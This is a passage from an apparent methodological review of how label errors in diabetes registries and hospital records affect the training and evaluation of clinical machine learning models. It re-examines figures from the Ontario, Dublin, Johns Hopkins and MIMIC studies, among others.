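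For the same reason, good calibration in the other groups is weak evidence that a model predicts true risk well. In the earlier example, a monthly visitor had a true yearly risk of 1% and a recorded risk of 1.9%, while a rare visitor had a true risk of 2% and a recorded risk of 1.2%. Suppose a model predicts 2.0% for the monthly visitor and 1.2% for the rare visitor. The first prediction is slightly above the recorded risk and the second matches it, but the first is twice the true risk and the second is 40% below it.

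Rosella and Harish (2022), in *Machine Learning Applied to Routinely Collected Health Administrative Data*, call this kind of subgroup check essential and suggest recalibrating the model where the check finds discrepancies. They rightly warn that underestimating risk could widen existing gaps in care. But recalibrating to registry labels would only change the monthly visitor's predicted risk from 2.0% to 1.9% and leave the rare visitor's at 1.2%. Researchers would need outcome data from outside the claims to find the larger error.

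### "Almost no healthy patients"

The complications model predicts whether a person with diabetes will need hospital or ambulatory care three years later for one of five problems: very high or low blood sugar, tissue infection, eye disease, cardiovascular events or amputation. A false registry entry puts someone without diabetes into the study, but it doesn't make their recorded outcome wrong, because outcomes come from care records.

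Ravaut and colleagues wrongly infer from the registry's 97% specificity that "there are almost no healthy patients in our cohort". Ontario has roughly nine million adults without diabetes, so listing 3% of them by mistake adds 270,000 people, about 17% of the cohort. Even at 98.5% specificity, about 9% of the cohort would not have diabetes. The relevant measure is positive predictive value (PPV), the share of listed people who have the disease. Manuel and colleagues put it at 69.8% for the 2005 list.

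The study's entry rule probably let in many more people who did not have diabetes at the time. It accepted anyone whom the registry had flagged "at some point in their life", including people diagnosed after the period that supplied the inputs. The onset paper estimates that 785,000 Ontarians had diabetes in 2009 and 1,144,000 in 2016. A steady rise between those years would give about 940,000 at the start of 2012, but the complications cohort contains 1,567,636 people who were alive then. Unless the two papers counted very differently, around 40% of the cohort had no recorded diagnosis yet.

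The number of training examples also suggests that the researchers kept the years before diagnosis. Each person could supply one example per quarter from 2011 to 2014, for a maximum of 16, and the average was 15.4. The paper lists exclusions for death and recent immigration, but none for quarters before diagnosis.

If some people in the registry don't have diabetes, the AUC is harder to interpret, because a model can score well by separating them from people who do. Suppose 40% of the people without a complication also have no diabetes. If the model has an AUC of 0.70 among people with diabetes and ranks complication cases above people without diabetes 85% of the time, its overall AUC is 0.76. The effect should be strongest for complications that are rare without diabetes, such as very low blood sugar, and weaker for heart attacks. The published AUCs ranged from 0.689 for amputation to 0.844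 for very high or low blood sugar. That is compatible with this explanation, but the outcomes also differ in many other ways. Recalculating the AUC only for people diagnosed with diabetes before the observation window would show whether the explanation is correct.

The complications model also overpredicted at the top of the risk range. Ravaut and colleagues suggest that missing data on body mass index, smoking and blood markers may be one reason. Missing inputs make it harder to distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk, but they don't by themselves raise predictions above the observed average. For example, a model that used only age could still be well calibrated.

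### Sliding windows and late diagnoses

The same paper describes its sliding-window design as "robust" to the delay between first symptoms and diagnosis. This is partly true for the complications model. The windows follow the calendar, so a late diabetes date does not shift them as it did in 2019. The researchers chose a visit for a complication as the outcome because their data show when a person sought care, not when the complication began. The model can therefore predict the date of care without the date of onset.

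The argument does not apply to the onset model, which uses the same kind of windows but takes its label from the registry. With the 18-month coding delay, Helen is diagnosed in December 2013 but recorded in June 2015. The correct date would give three training examples labeled "no" for the first three quarters of 2013 and one labeled "yes" for the last. The recorded date gives eight labeled "no", one for each quarter of 2013 and 2014. These labels train the model to predict no diabetes from her history, even though she had the diagnosis throughout 2014.

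The five-year buffer, not the sliding windows, keeps signs of treatment out of the inputs. The same windows with a short buffer would let them in. The researchers also ran the complications model with buffers of one and five years, which shows how performance changes with the time horizon, not with errors in the dates. To test robustness to date errors, they would have to train the model on the recorded dates and score it against dates from charts.

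### Later models and the search for an external validation

The group later modelled other outcomes. In *Developing Machine Learning Algorithms on Routinely Collected Administrative Health Data*, Harish, Ravaut and colleagues (2022) summarize four Ontario models: the two from 2021 and two that predict hospital admissions, one for COVID-19 and one for conditions that good outpatient care can often keep out of hospital. Only the onset model takes its label from the diabetes registry. The Population Health Analytics Lab's *ODBM Technical Appendix* (2025) describes a later project that uses case definitions to identify people with any of 22 chronic diseases, including diabetes, and each definition has its own error rates.

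The two 2021 papers tested their models on new patients in a later year, which guards against overfitting and against some changes over time. But the test patients' labels came from the same registry. Both papers called for external and prospective validation. None of the three models appears to have a published external validation.

Researchers developed the Diabetes Population Risk Tool on 19,861 people and tested it on 26,465 others in Ontario and 9,899 in Manitoba. Manitoba is a harder test because doctors there may bill differently. However, the outcome still came from a diabetes registry, so the test would miss errors common to both provinces.

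*Development and Validation of a Canadian Prediction Equation for Incident CKD* avoids part of this problem. The study tested a model of chronic kidney disease on Ontario data and defined the outcome by a laboratory measure of kidney function. It also checked a stricter definition that required repeat measurements at least 90 days apart. This outcome doesn't depend on the diagnosis code a doctor chooses, but it still depends on whether the doctor orders a test. A similar check of the diabetes models could use the province's glucose and HbA1c results.

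Such a check would have practical value. In *AI for Diabetes Prediction & Prevention*, the Canadian research organization CIFAR sets out a plan to deploy "already-validated" risk models with health planners in Peel Region, west of Toronto. Rosella, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *A participatory approach to deploy responsible artificial intelligence*, also call the models validated and discuss how to involve the community in their use. If these are the 2021 models, "validated" means they predict what the registry will record. The Population Health Analytics Lab's *CIFAR's AI for Diabetes Prediction and Prevention (AI4DPP) Solution Network* reports that in November 2025 the team was still designing a dashboard with residents, policy makers and health care providers.

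## Studies that rebuilt a cohort under different rules

When a study uses only one case definition, readers cannot tell how much its result depends on that definition. Researchers can find out by applying a different definition to the same records and repeating the analysis. Since the records stay the same, any change in the result comes from the definition. This needs no reference standard, which makes it much cheaper than a chart review, but it can't show which result is closer to the truth unless one of the definitions was plainly a mistake.

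### Two definitions of type 2 diabetes in Ontario

Houlden, Thayalan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Ontarians with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus in Administrative Data*, applied two definitions to people in the Ontario Diabetes Database between October 2013 and September 2015. The sensitive definition accepted two physician visits for diabetes within a year, one claim for a diabetes drug, or one hospital stay with a diabetes code. The specific definition required three physician visits within a year. The sensitive definition gave a cohort of 1,093,812 people with type 2 diabetes, compared with 783,228 under the specific definition.

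Houlden and colleagues concluded that the two cohorts were similar overall. Their averages are close partly because the cohorts overlap. Anyone with three visits in a year also has two, so the smaller cohort is included in the larger one and makes up 72% of it. Subtracting the smaller cohort from the larger leaves the 310,584 people who meet only the sensitive definition. The last column below shows the result, assuming the larger cohort contains all of the smaller one.

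| | Specific definition | Sensitive definition | Sensitive definition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 64.8 | 64.1 | 62 |
| Male | 53.6% | 52.4% | 49% |
| HbA1c below 7% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 86% |
| High blood pressure | 79.8% | 77.3% | 71% |
| Depression | 15.0% | 15.6% | 17% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 3.7% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

The extra people have much lower blood sugar and far less eye disease. Many probably have mild or well-controlled diabetes, so they have little reason to see a doctor about it three times a year. Others may not have diabetes at all, since healthy people also have an HbA1c below 7%.

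In a chart check by Lipscombe and colleagues, loosening the rule from three claims in a year to two added about eight true cases and nine false ones per 1,000 adults, so roughly half of the people who qualified only under the looser rule had no diabetes in their charts. The share without diabetes is probably lower among the extra people in the study by Houlden and colleagues, because many of them qualified through a drug claim or a hospital record.

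In the supplement to Houlden and colleagues, microalbuminuria, an early sign of kidney damage, was more common under the sensitive definition (29.0%) than under the specific one (22.4%), which implies 46% among the people included only by the sensitive definition. This is inconsistent with their having milder diabetes, which should cause less kidney damage, so the analysis may have picked up test results differently in the two cohorts.

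Two definitions can also give similar totals but label different people. *Investigating concordance in diabetes diagnosis between primary care charts (electronic medical records)* compared definitions in 19,443 patients of 22 family doctors in southwestern Ontario, and the share with diabetes ranged from 5.0% to 12.0% depending on the definition. One definition identified 2,180 people, 245 more than the registry's rule did. The reported sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 98% are consistent with about 1,635 people meeting both definitions. If so, about 545 people met only the first definition and 300 met only the registry's, so switching rules would change about 845 labels while changing the total by 245.

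### An exclusion that removed the outcome

Both Ontario definitions were defensible, but a study of US veterans shows the effect of correcting a wrong rule. In *The Incidence of Diabetes Among 2,777,768 Veterans*, Wander, Lowy and colleagues (2022) used Veterans Health Administration electronic health records to test whether people developed diabetes more often after COVID-19. They meant to exclude everyone who already had diabetes, then count new cases from diagnosis codes, laboratory results and prescriptions.

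According to *Erratum. The Incidence of Diabetes Among 2,777,768 Veterans* (2023), the analysis had instead excluded people with a diabetes code at any time, including during follow-up. If a doctor entered a diabetes code for a veteran two months after the infection, the analysis excluded that veteran. The only new cases left were people with abnormal test results or diabetes drugs but no diabetes code.

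The researchers noticed the problem during a follow-up analysis, repeated the work and had an independent analyst check the new code. The table gives the odds ratios for men, with 95% confidence intervals. For an outcome this rare, an odds ratio of 2 means roughly twice the risk.

| New diabetes in men after COVID-19 | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Within 120 days | 2.56 (2.32 to 2.83) | 1.75 (1.63 to 1.88) |
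| Whole follow-up | 1.95 (1.80 to 2.12) | 1.44 (1.36 to 1.52) |

The association remained after the correction, but the excess risk within 120 days fell from 156% to 75%, and the original and corrected confidence intervals do not overlap. Confidence intervals account for chance, which has little effect in a cohort of 2.8 million people, but they do not account for errors in the outcome.

The mistake must have removed a larger share of new cases among men without COVID-19, because removing the same share from both groups would hardly have changed the odds ratio. A plausible reason is that infected men had more blood tests, and some took steroids, which raise blood sugar. This would have made them more likely to have an abnormal result or a short course of treatment that no doctor coded as diabetes. The odds ratios changed less for men in hospital, who were all under close observation, and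 this supports the explanation. Neither version found an association among women.

The study estimated an association and did not train a prediction model, but the same error in a model's training data would remove the new cases that doctors had documented best.

### Faulty label code in hospital datasets

Researchers often reuse each other's code for building labels, so one mistake can affect many models. In *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2026) found two errors in the label code of PyHealth, a toolkit that turns hospital records into datasets for machine learning. Several earlier models had relied on that code. The study used MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public sets of electronic hospital records, rather than a disease registry. The outcomes were death and readmission within 15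 days of discharge, so the errors did not involve diagnosis codes.

Jeon and colleagues corrected two errors in the program that labeled patients' visits, then regenerated the cohorts. The program had sorted each patient's visits by row number instead of date, so it sometimes attached the death label to a visit earlier than the last one before death. It had also measured the time to readmission from the previous admission instead of the previous discharge.

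| Share of positive labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-III | 5.42% | 10.83% |
| Readmission, MIMIC-III | 54.82% | 21.60% |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 19.16% | 38.13% |
| Readmission, MIMIC-IV | 46.50% | 48.84% |

The MIMIC-IV shares partly reflect sampling, since the researchers chose how many patients with and without each outcome to include. The MIMIC-III readmission figure is the most striking, and it cannot be explained by the error of measuring the gap from admission to admission instead of from discharge to the next admission. The gap from discharge is always shorter, so correcting the error can only add readmissions within the 15 days.

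The sorting error is a more likely cause. If visits are out of order, the "next" admission may have an earlier date, which makes the gap negative. A program that checks only whether the gap is under 15 days would count that admission as a readmission. Part of the drop could also come from the regenerated cohort, if it contains different patients.

Correcting the labels changes what counts as a good accuracy score. A model that always predicted "no readmission" would be correct about 45% of the time on the original MIMIC-III labels and about 78% of the time on the corrected ones. A basic neural network in the comparison reached 74% on the corrected labels, which is well above the original baseline but worse than always predicting "no readmission". Jeon and colleagues reran and retuned all the models they compared, so the new scores can't be compared with those in earlier papers.

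A label can also be wrong because the labeling program looked at the wrong hospital stay. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) describes a dataset of chest X-rays and MIMIC-IV records with eight disease labels per patient. The paper reports a rule that reproduces all eight labels for 10,477 of the 10,479 patients. Under this rule, a label is positive if a keyword appears in the title of any diagnosis from the patient's last admission in the file, which is not necessarily the most recent one.

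When the researchers applied the same rule to the admission that each X-ray came from, at least one label changed for 36.8% of the X-rays. The keywords also caused errors. The most common match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis "without current pathological fracture", and only 11.1% of patients labeled with tuberculosis had a tuberculosis diagnosis. The others had a skin-test reaction or a code for past disease.

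### One model retrained under several definitions

Correcting labels shows how many outcomes change, but researchers have to retrain a model to learn how those changes affect it. In *Assessing the Impact of Computable Type 2 Diabetes Phenotypes*, Sood, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied five definitions of type 2 diabetes to the health records and claims of 15,338 patients at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Only 36% of the patients met all five definitions, and 15% met none. For each definition, the researchers trained models on the patients who met it to predict hospital admissions and emergency visits.

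Across the five definitions, the AUCs for predicting admissions in the same year as the inputs ranged from about 0.785 to 0.80. The definition used by Medicare's data warehouse, which relies on diagnosis codes alone, had the highest. When Sood and colleagues used one year's records to predict the next year's admissions, that definition's AUC fell to 0.70, the lowest of the five. They suggest that it leaves out patients the model should have learned from.

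Here the definition determines which patients are in the study, as in the Ontario complications model, while the outcome stays the same. Each AUC therefore describes a different group of patients. Patients averaged 3.57 admissions over the study years under the Medicare definition, compared with 2.70 under another definition, so part of the difference in AUC may come from differences between the patients rather than from what the model learned.

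Vrudhula, Stern and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Case and Control Selection on Training Artificial Intelligence Screening*, separated the effect of case definition on training from its effect on testing. They trained a neural network to detect cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart, from electrocardiograms at the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. They kept the network the same and varied which patients counted as cases in training. The broadest group was 990 patients with any amyloidosis code, and the strictest was 168 patients from a specialist clinic with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy or scan. They tested each version twice on the hospital's general patient population, first using the coded cases and then only the clinic cases.

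| Cases used in training | AUC, all coded cases in the test | AUC, clinic cases in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Any amyloidosis code | 0.702 | 0.844 |
| Code plus signs of heart involvement | 0.728 | 0.866 |
| Confirmed in the clinic | 0.720 | 0.880 |

Using stricter case definitions in the test set raised the AUC by about 0.14 to 0.16 for every version of the network the researchers tested, while using them in the training set raised it by less than 0.04, with overlapping confidence intervals. The network trained only on clinic patients scored 0.880 when tested on clinic patients and 0.720 when tested on everyone with a code. A paper that used only clinic patients for both training and testing would have reported the 0.880.

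The gain from stricter test cases reflects more than label error. Some patients identified by diagnosis codes have amyloidosis in other organs, which an electrocardiogram may not show. Vrudhula and colleagues think clinic patients also have later, more obvious disease, which is easier to detect but less useful to find by screening. The clinic figures also come from few people, because a tenth of the patients went into the test set, which would be about 17 from the clinic.

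The small gain from stricter training cases is also hard to interpret, because the clinic version had far fewer cases. Cleaner labels may have helped while the smaller sample hurt. The loss of data would matter less in a registry with hundreds of thousands of cases.

Exclusions among the controls reduced performance more. A network whose training controls all had one type of heart failure reached an AUC of 0.767 on a test set chosen in the same way, but only 0.467, worse than guessing, on the general patient population. The network had probably learned to treat signs of heart failure as evidence against amyloidosis, which fails in a population where most people without amyloidosis don't have heart failure.

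No published study appears to have retrained a diabetes onset model under several lookback periods. Such a study seems worth doing, given the Quebec lookback counts.

### Excluding doubtful records from training, testing or both

Vrudhula and colleagues' table also shows why it matters where researchers drop doubtful records. If they drop them only from training, as in the first column, the score still covers the whole original population, with the labels as recorded. If they drop them only from testing, the score covers only people whose status is clear and leaves out those the model is most likely to get wrong. If they drop them from both, the score again covers only the clear cases, and the model has been trained only on clear cases too.

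The AUC doesn't show how these choices affect calibration. In the earlier example, 800 of 100,000 people without diabetes develop it in a year, and the registry lists 986. Suppose that 300 of the listed people have only two claims, that half of those 300 are false cases, and that the model's average prediction equals the share of cases in its training data.

| Doubtful cases removed from | Average predicted risk | Recorded risk in the test | Apparent calibration |
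|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99% | 0.99% | Correct |
| Training only | 0.69% | 0.99% | 30% too low |
| Testing only | 0.99% | 0.69% | 43% too high |
| Both | 0.69% | 0.69% | Correct |

The true risk in the whole population is 0.80%, so the two models that look correct are off by 23% and 14%, in opposite directions. The Dutch heart disease model that van Os and colleagues trained on diagnosis codes alone followed the training-only pattern.

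Removing doubtful cases can also change the mix of cases that remain. Someone with only two diabetes claims is more likely to see doctors infrequently than someone with ten, so a rule that drops such people leaves a higher share of frequent visitors among the cases. If the model uses visit frequency as an input, these cases will be easier to identify, and its AUC may rise for that reason alone.

In the 2019 Ontario study, researchers excluded 4.1% of the diabetes cohort before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the model's published AUC belongs in the last row, where the exclusion applies to both sets. They could have put those people back in the test set and scored the finished model again without retraining it. The difference between the two AUCs would have shown how much the exclusion affected the test score.

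## Experiments with corrected and deliberately corrupted labels

Rebuilding a cohort under a new case definition changes many labels at once and often changes which patients are in the study. Researchers can isolate the effect of wrong labels by comparing them with better labels for the same patients, or by adding known errors to labels they trust. Most experiments of both kinds use electronic health records or hospital data rather than insurance claims, and the one most relevant to diabetes registries comes from a maternity hospital.

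### Gestational diabetes in Dublin

In *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning*, Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025) studied gestational diabetes at the Coombe Hospital in Dublin. Midwives there record the condition by choosing "diabetes developed during pregnancy" from a drop-down list. The team that treats the condition keeps a separate database and adds a woman when a laboratory oral glucose tolerance test confirms the diagnosis. The researchers used the team's database as the reference standard for 37,651 electronic records from 2018 to 2022.

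| | In the team's database | Not in the team's database |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as gestational diabetes | 3,388 | 771 |
| Not recorded | 564 | 32,928 |

The hospital record had a sensitivity of 85.7%, a specificity of 97.7% and a positive predictive value of 81.5%, almost the same as the standard Ontario rule had in the chart studies.

The researchers then trained models to predict gestational diabetes from 79 inputs available at a woman's first hospital visit, usually around the 12th week of pregnancy. They used 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing. For their validated labels, they kept only the records on which the two databases agreed, rather than correcting the others.

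To see how errors in training labels affect a model, the researchers trained each type of model once on the recorded labels and once on the validated ones, then tested both versions on the same test set with validated labels.

| Model | AUC, trained on recorded labels | AUC, trained on validated labels | Average precision, recorded | Average precision, validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.451 | 0.450 |
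| Random forest | 0.797 | 0.801 | 0.418 | 0.419 |
| XGBoost | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.389 | 0.393 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.818 | 0.816 | 0.456 | 0.450 |

Correcting the training labels made almost no difference. For logistic regression, the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious, was 0.98 with recorded labels and 0.96 with validated ones. One reason is that the 771 false cases and the 564 missed cases nearly cancel out, so the recorded frequency of gestational diabetes (11.0%) is close to the frequency in the validated labels (10.5%). In the Dutch heart disease study, nothing offset the missed events, and calibration worsened.

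The result is weaker evidence than it seems that label errors are harmless, because the validated test set excludes every woman whose label was in doubt. If the model learned something wrong about these women from the recorded labels, this test could not detect it.

Germaine and colleagues attribute the result to the small share of wrong labels (3.5%) and suggest that errors below about 5% have no noticeable effect on training. Relying on that threshold would be dangerous for a rare outcome. In the earlier example of 100,000 people with 800 true new cases of diabetes, suppose the definition finds 688 of them and wrongly lists 2.3% of healthy people, as in Dublin. Only 2.4% of all labels would be wrong, but 77% of the recorded new cases would be false.

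### A smaller fall in AUC than the formula predicts

The researchers also tested the logistic regression trained on validated labels against the recorded labels. Its AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.814 and its average precision from 0.450 to 0.395.

The AUC formula predicts a much larger fall if errors are unrelated to the inputs. The share of false cases among the women recorded as having gestational diabetes is 771 out of 4,159, or 18.5%. The share of missed cases among the others is 564 out of 33,492, or 1.7%. The formula then gives:

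measured AUC = (1 − 0.185 − 0.017) × 0.817 + (0.185 + 0.017)/2 ≈ 0.75

These counts cover all the records, including those from 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing for gestational diabetes. The models use no records from that year, and the paper gives no separate counts for the 30% of records used for testing. Without 2020, the PPV was 84% and the sensitivity 85%, which would put the expected AUC at 0.76.

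The size of the modeling dataset is also unclear. The paper describes a validated dataset of 27,561 records with 3,188 cases. But the PPVs with and without 2020 imply that about 530 of the 3,388 true positives date from that year, and excluding them would leave only about 2,860. The dataset described may include records from 2020, or the figures may come from a different version of the data. The data are not public, so other researchers cannot recount them.

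Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.76 and 0.814, since the 95% confidence interval for the AUC on validated labels is 0.803 to 0.832. The model probably scores the false positives higher than ordinary healthy women. If missed cases score like other cases, an AUC of 0.814 on the recorded labels requires the model to rank false positives above roughly 83% of healthy women. It ranks confirmed cases above 81.7% of healthy women, so it would be assigning false positives and confirmed cases about the same risk.

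Feature-dependent error could produce this pattern. The inputs include body mass index, family history of diabetes and gestational diabetes in an earlier pregnancy. A midwife might choose the drop-down entry for a woman who had diabetes in her last pregnancy, or for one with several risk factors and a borderline test result. The model would give both women a high risk because of the same factors that led the midwife to choose the entry. The AUC of 0.814 would then partly reflect how well the model predicts recording errors.

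Some of the false positives may instead be real cases missing from the team's database, which staff maintain by hand and which includes only women with a positive glucose tolerance test. The PPV of the hospital record dropped to 70% in 2020, when Irish hospitals replaced that test with shorter ones, perhaps because the database missed women diagnosed in other ways. But omissions alone could explain the AUC only if they accounted for nearly all the false positives. If half of the 771 women had gestational diabetes and the rest resembled other healthy women, the expected AUC would be 0.78.

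The fall in average precision makes both explanations less plausible. The recorded-risk formula gives an average precision of about 0.857 × 0.450 + 0.023 × 0.550 = 0.40 for errors unrelated to the inputs, very close to the reported 0.395. If the false positives had ranked just like confirmed cases, they would have offset the missed cases near the top of the ranking, and average precision would hardly have changed.

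The AUC therefore suggests that the model can predict the errors, while the average precision suggests that it cannot. Both results could occur together if most false positives had moderately high predicted risks and many missed cases ranked near the very top, or if the validated and recorded test sets differed in some other way, such as the share of cases. Germaine and colleagues could settle the question by reporting the model's predictions for the mislabeled women. They could also test the model on all women with the team's database as the label, which would keep the doubtful records in the test.

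### Errors added at random

In a further experiment, the researchers changed between 0% and 90% of the validated positive labels to negative and between 0% and 90% of the negative labels to positive. They trained a model on each of the 100 resulting sets of labels. Performance on the clean test set declined gradually as errors increased, and false positives reduced it more than missed cases did. Germaine and colleagues cite a similar decline in a study of medical images by Ju and colleagues, where the average AUC fell from 0.803 with 10% of training labels wrong to 0.776 with 40% wrong.

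The researchers then left the training labels clean and corrupted the test labels in the same way. The AUC formula should hold closely here, because they chose at random which labels to flip. The table shows what the formula predicts for a model with a true AUC of 0.817 when 11.6% of women are cases, as in the paper's description of the validated dataset.

| Negatives turned into positives | Positives turned into negatives | Share labeled as cases | Expected AUC |
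|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12% | 0.82 |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0% | 50% | 6% | 0.80 |
| 0% | 90% | 1% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0% | 56% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0% | 91% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 0.33 |

The reported results match these predictions. AUC fell steadily as false positives increased, while missed cases had little effect unless combined with false positives. As in the earlier diabetes example, false positives lower AUC more than missed cases do because healthy people greatly outnumber cases.

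Average precision first fell and then rose as the researchers added false positives to the test set. Once 91% of women carry a positive label, even a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.91, so the rise doesn't mean that the model improved. A registry with many false cases could therefore inflate a model's average precision, particularly compared with a cleaner registry where the disease appears rarer.

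### Dropped codes, replaced codes and shifted dates

The Dublin simulation changed finished labels, but registry errors usually begin in the records that analysts use to derive the labels. Sood, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Effect of Electronic Health Record Data Quality*, introduced errors into the records themselves. They applied five definitions of type 2 diabetes to the health records of 207,813 Johns Hopkins patients with some sign of diabetes. In the unaltered records, 47,326 patients (23%) met all five definitions. The researchers then removed codes, replaced them or shifted their dates, and counted how many patients still met each definition.

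Researchers removed diagnosis codes at random in steps of 10%. Once all the codes were gone, the Medicare definition, which uses only diagnosis codes, identified no patients. Another definition, which also accepts drugs and laboratory results, still identified about 60% of its original patients, and a third definition identified 21%. For most definitions, the number of patients identified fell gradually until about 80% of the codes were missing.

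When codes are lost at random, the resulting label errors depend on how many claims a patient has. Suppose a registry requires two diabetes claims, with no limit on the time between them, and half of all diabetes claims disappear at random. A patient who had exactly two claims has a 25% chance of staying on the list, while a patient who had ten has a 99% chance. The registry would mostly lose people who rarely see a doctor, even though every claim was equally likely to disappear. A simulation that flips finished labels at random misses this effect.

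Replacing codes with others of the same type had a similar effect to removing them. With 75 to 100% of diagnosis codes replaced, the three most affected definitions identified only 27 to 45% of their original patients. They still identified some patients at 100% replacement because the replacements included other diabetes codes.

Shifting the diagnosis dates by 30 to 365 days had much less effect, and every definition kept at least 85% of its patients. This is unsurprising if all of a patient's diagnosis dates move together, since the gaps between them stay the same. But the number of patients found is the wrong measure for a model of disease onset. In the 2021 Ontario design, which labels each quarter separately, a shift of 365 days would place every "yes" label about four quarters too late, even though nearly all the patients would still be found. Sood and colleagues trained no risk model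 and had no reference standard, so their experiment shows how fragile each definition is but not how accurate it was originally.

Data entry errors in a model's inputs can also make a correct model fail a calibration test. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, simulated cases in which the model was correct but a few records had a corrupted input, such as a value in the wrong units. One corrupted record per thousand raised the false-alarm rate of a standard calibration test from 5% to 12%, and ten per thousand raised it to 63%. A new test, which pools patients with similar predicted risks before comparing predictions with outcomes, had false-alarm rates of 5.6% and 9.7% at the same two levels of corruption.

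### Repairs and the labels used to score them

Researchers have tried to correct label errors at several stages, from the records to model training. These methods require different data, and few studies tested them on reliably clean labels.

| Repair | What it needs | What researchers scored it against |
|---|---|---|
| Training that tolerates wrong labels | The faulty labels and careful tuning | Test results without added errors, though imperfect themselves |
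| A model that flags miscoded patients | Laboratory results, drug records and physicians to review the flags | Recorded codes, plus physicians' judgment of a few disagreements |
| Probabilistic case definitions | A group of near-certain cases and detailed records | Published chart reviews |
| Review by a language model | Clinical notes or detailed structured records, and a tested prompt | Human reviewers |

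In *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024) used training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels to build neural networks that recognize COVID-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs. The training data came from 22,737 visits to a hospital group in Portsmouth, England, including 1,182 by patients with a positive PCR test. The researchers changed 10 to 40% of the positive labels to negative and 0.5% of the negative labels to positive.

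Their preferred method penalizes the network when its prediction for one patient differs from its predictions for similar patients. This makes it harder for the network to memorize a single wrong label. The table compares it with ordinary training on five test sets, both with no added label errors and at the highest rate of added errors.

| Test set | Ordinary training, none added | Ordinary training, 40% | Neighbor method, none added | Neighbor method, 40% |
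|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Birmingham | 0.858 | 0.823 | 0.858 | 0.846 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.922 | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.929 |
| Oxford, second wave | 0.868 | 0.830 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Oxford, first wave | 0.843 | 0.805 | 0.845 | 0.842 |

The neighbor method raised the AUC by 0.023 to 0.037 when 40% of positives were mislabeled. When 10% were mislabeled, it did not consistently help, and ordinary training did slightly better at Portsmouth and Bedfordshire. A second method, which trains the network on blends of two patients and their labels, worked about as well as the neighbor method. A third, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, was the weakest of the three.

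The test labels had no added errors, but PCR tests detected only about 80 to 90% of infections. The first-wave Oxford set comes closest to having error-free labels because its patients without COVID-19 had visited before the pandemic. Encouragingly, the gain with 40% of labels wrong was also largest on that set.

The method is less promising for a registry that misses people who rarely see a doctor. These people resemble one another, so a missed case would have many other missed cases among its neighbors, and making their predictions more similar could reinforce the error. Yang and colleagues mention a method by Tjandra and colleagues that addresses feature-dependent errors in health records, but it requires a small set of patients with clean labels, which a registry would probably have to get by reviewing charts.

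Rashidian, Abell-Hart and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement*, trained a neural network on 275,407 stays at five US hospitals. The network used laboratory results, drugs and the codes of earlier stays to predict whether a stay would receive a diabetes code. Three physicians then reviewed 64 stays, all from two of the hospitals, for which the network confidently disagreed with the recorded code. The physicians knew neither the recorded code nor the network's prediction. They agreed with the network on 52 of the 64 stays. They did so on 37 of the 39 stays where they were confident of their own judgment and on 15 of the other 25.

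The researchers estimated from this review that 4.3% of patients were miscoded, with 2.4% lacking a diabetes code they should have had and 1.9% having one they should not. The estimate also applies the review's results to less confident disagreements, which the review did not sample. *Disease phenotyping using deep learning* (Rashidian, Hajagos and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by the same group, did sample them. Physicians sided with that study's network in 35 of 40 confident disagreements, but the study's totals imply that the network was right in only about 65% of the less confident ones. The study estimated that 9.07% of stays were miscoded among patients aged 50 and over at one hospital. The 2020 review covered that hospital and one other, and its estimates for the same hospital add up to between 2.7% and 5.6%. The later study included all ages and more recent years, so coding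 may have improved, but the gap also shows how uncertain such estimates are.

The researchers scored the network on the recorded codes, so its AUC of 0.96 measures how well it predicted those codes, not how well it detected diabetes. If the 4.3% estimate were right and the errors were random, even a perfect detector of diabetes would reach an AUC of only about 0.94 or 0.95 on those codes. So either fewer codes were wrong, or the network had learned some of the hospitals' coding habits along with the signs of diabetes.

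If coders regularly overlook diabetes in a certain kind of patient, a network trained on their codes may miss it too, and so fail to flag those errors when used to clean a registry. The physicians could not find such errors because they reviewed only cases where the network and the codes disagreed. They also saw the same data as the network, so they could not correct a judgment that depended on information missing from that data.

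**Probabilistic case definitions.** *A Systematic Review to Summarize and Critically Appraise Existing Phenotype Libraries* (2026) reports that chart review remains the standard for checking case definitions, but that many definitions have not been formally validated. Swerdel, Hripcsak and Ryan (2019) developed *PheValuator*, a tool that estimates a definition's accuracy without charts, and applied it to US claims data.

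The tool first selects people who almost certainly have the disease. For heart attacks, these are people with at least five heart attack diagnosis codes, two or more from hospital stays. It draws the comparison group from people with none of those codes. It then trains a model to distinguish the two groups using drugs, procedures, other diagnoses and laboratory tests, leaving out the codes that defined the groups to avoid circularity. The model then estimates the probability of disease for each person in a large random sample of up to about two million people.

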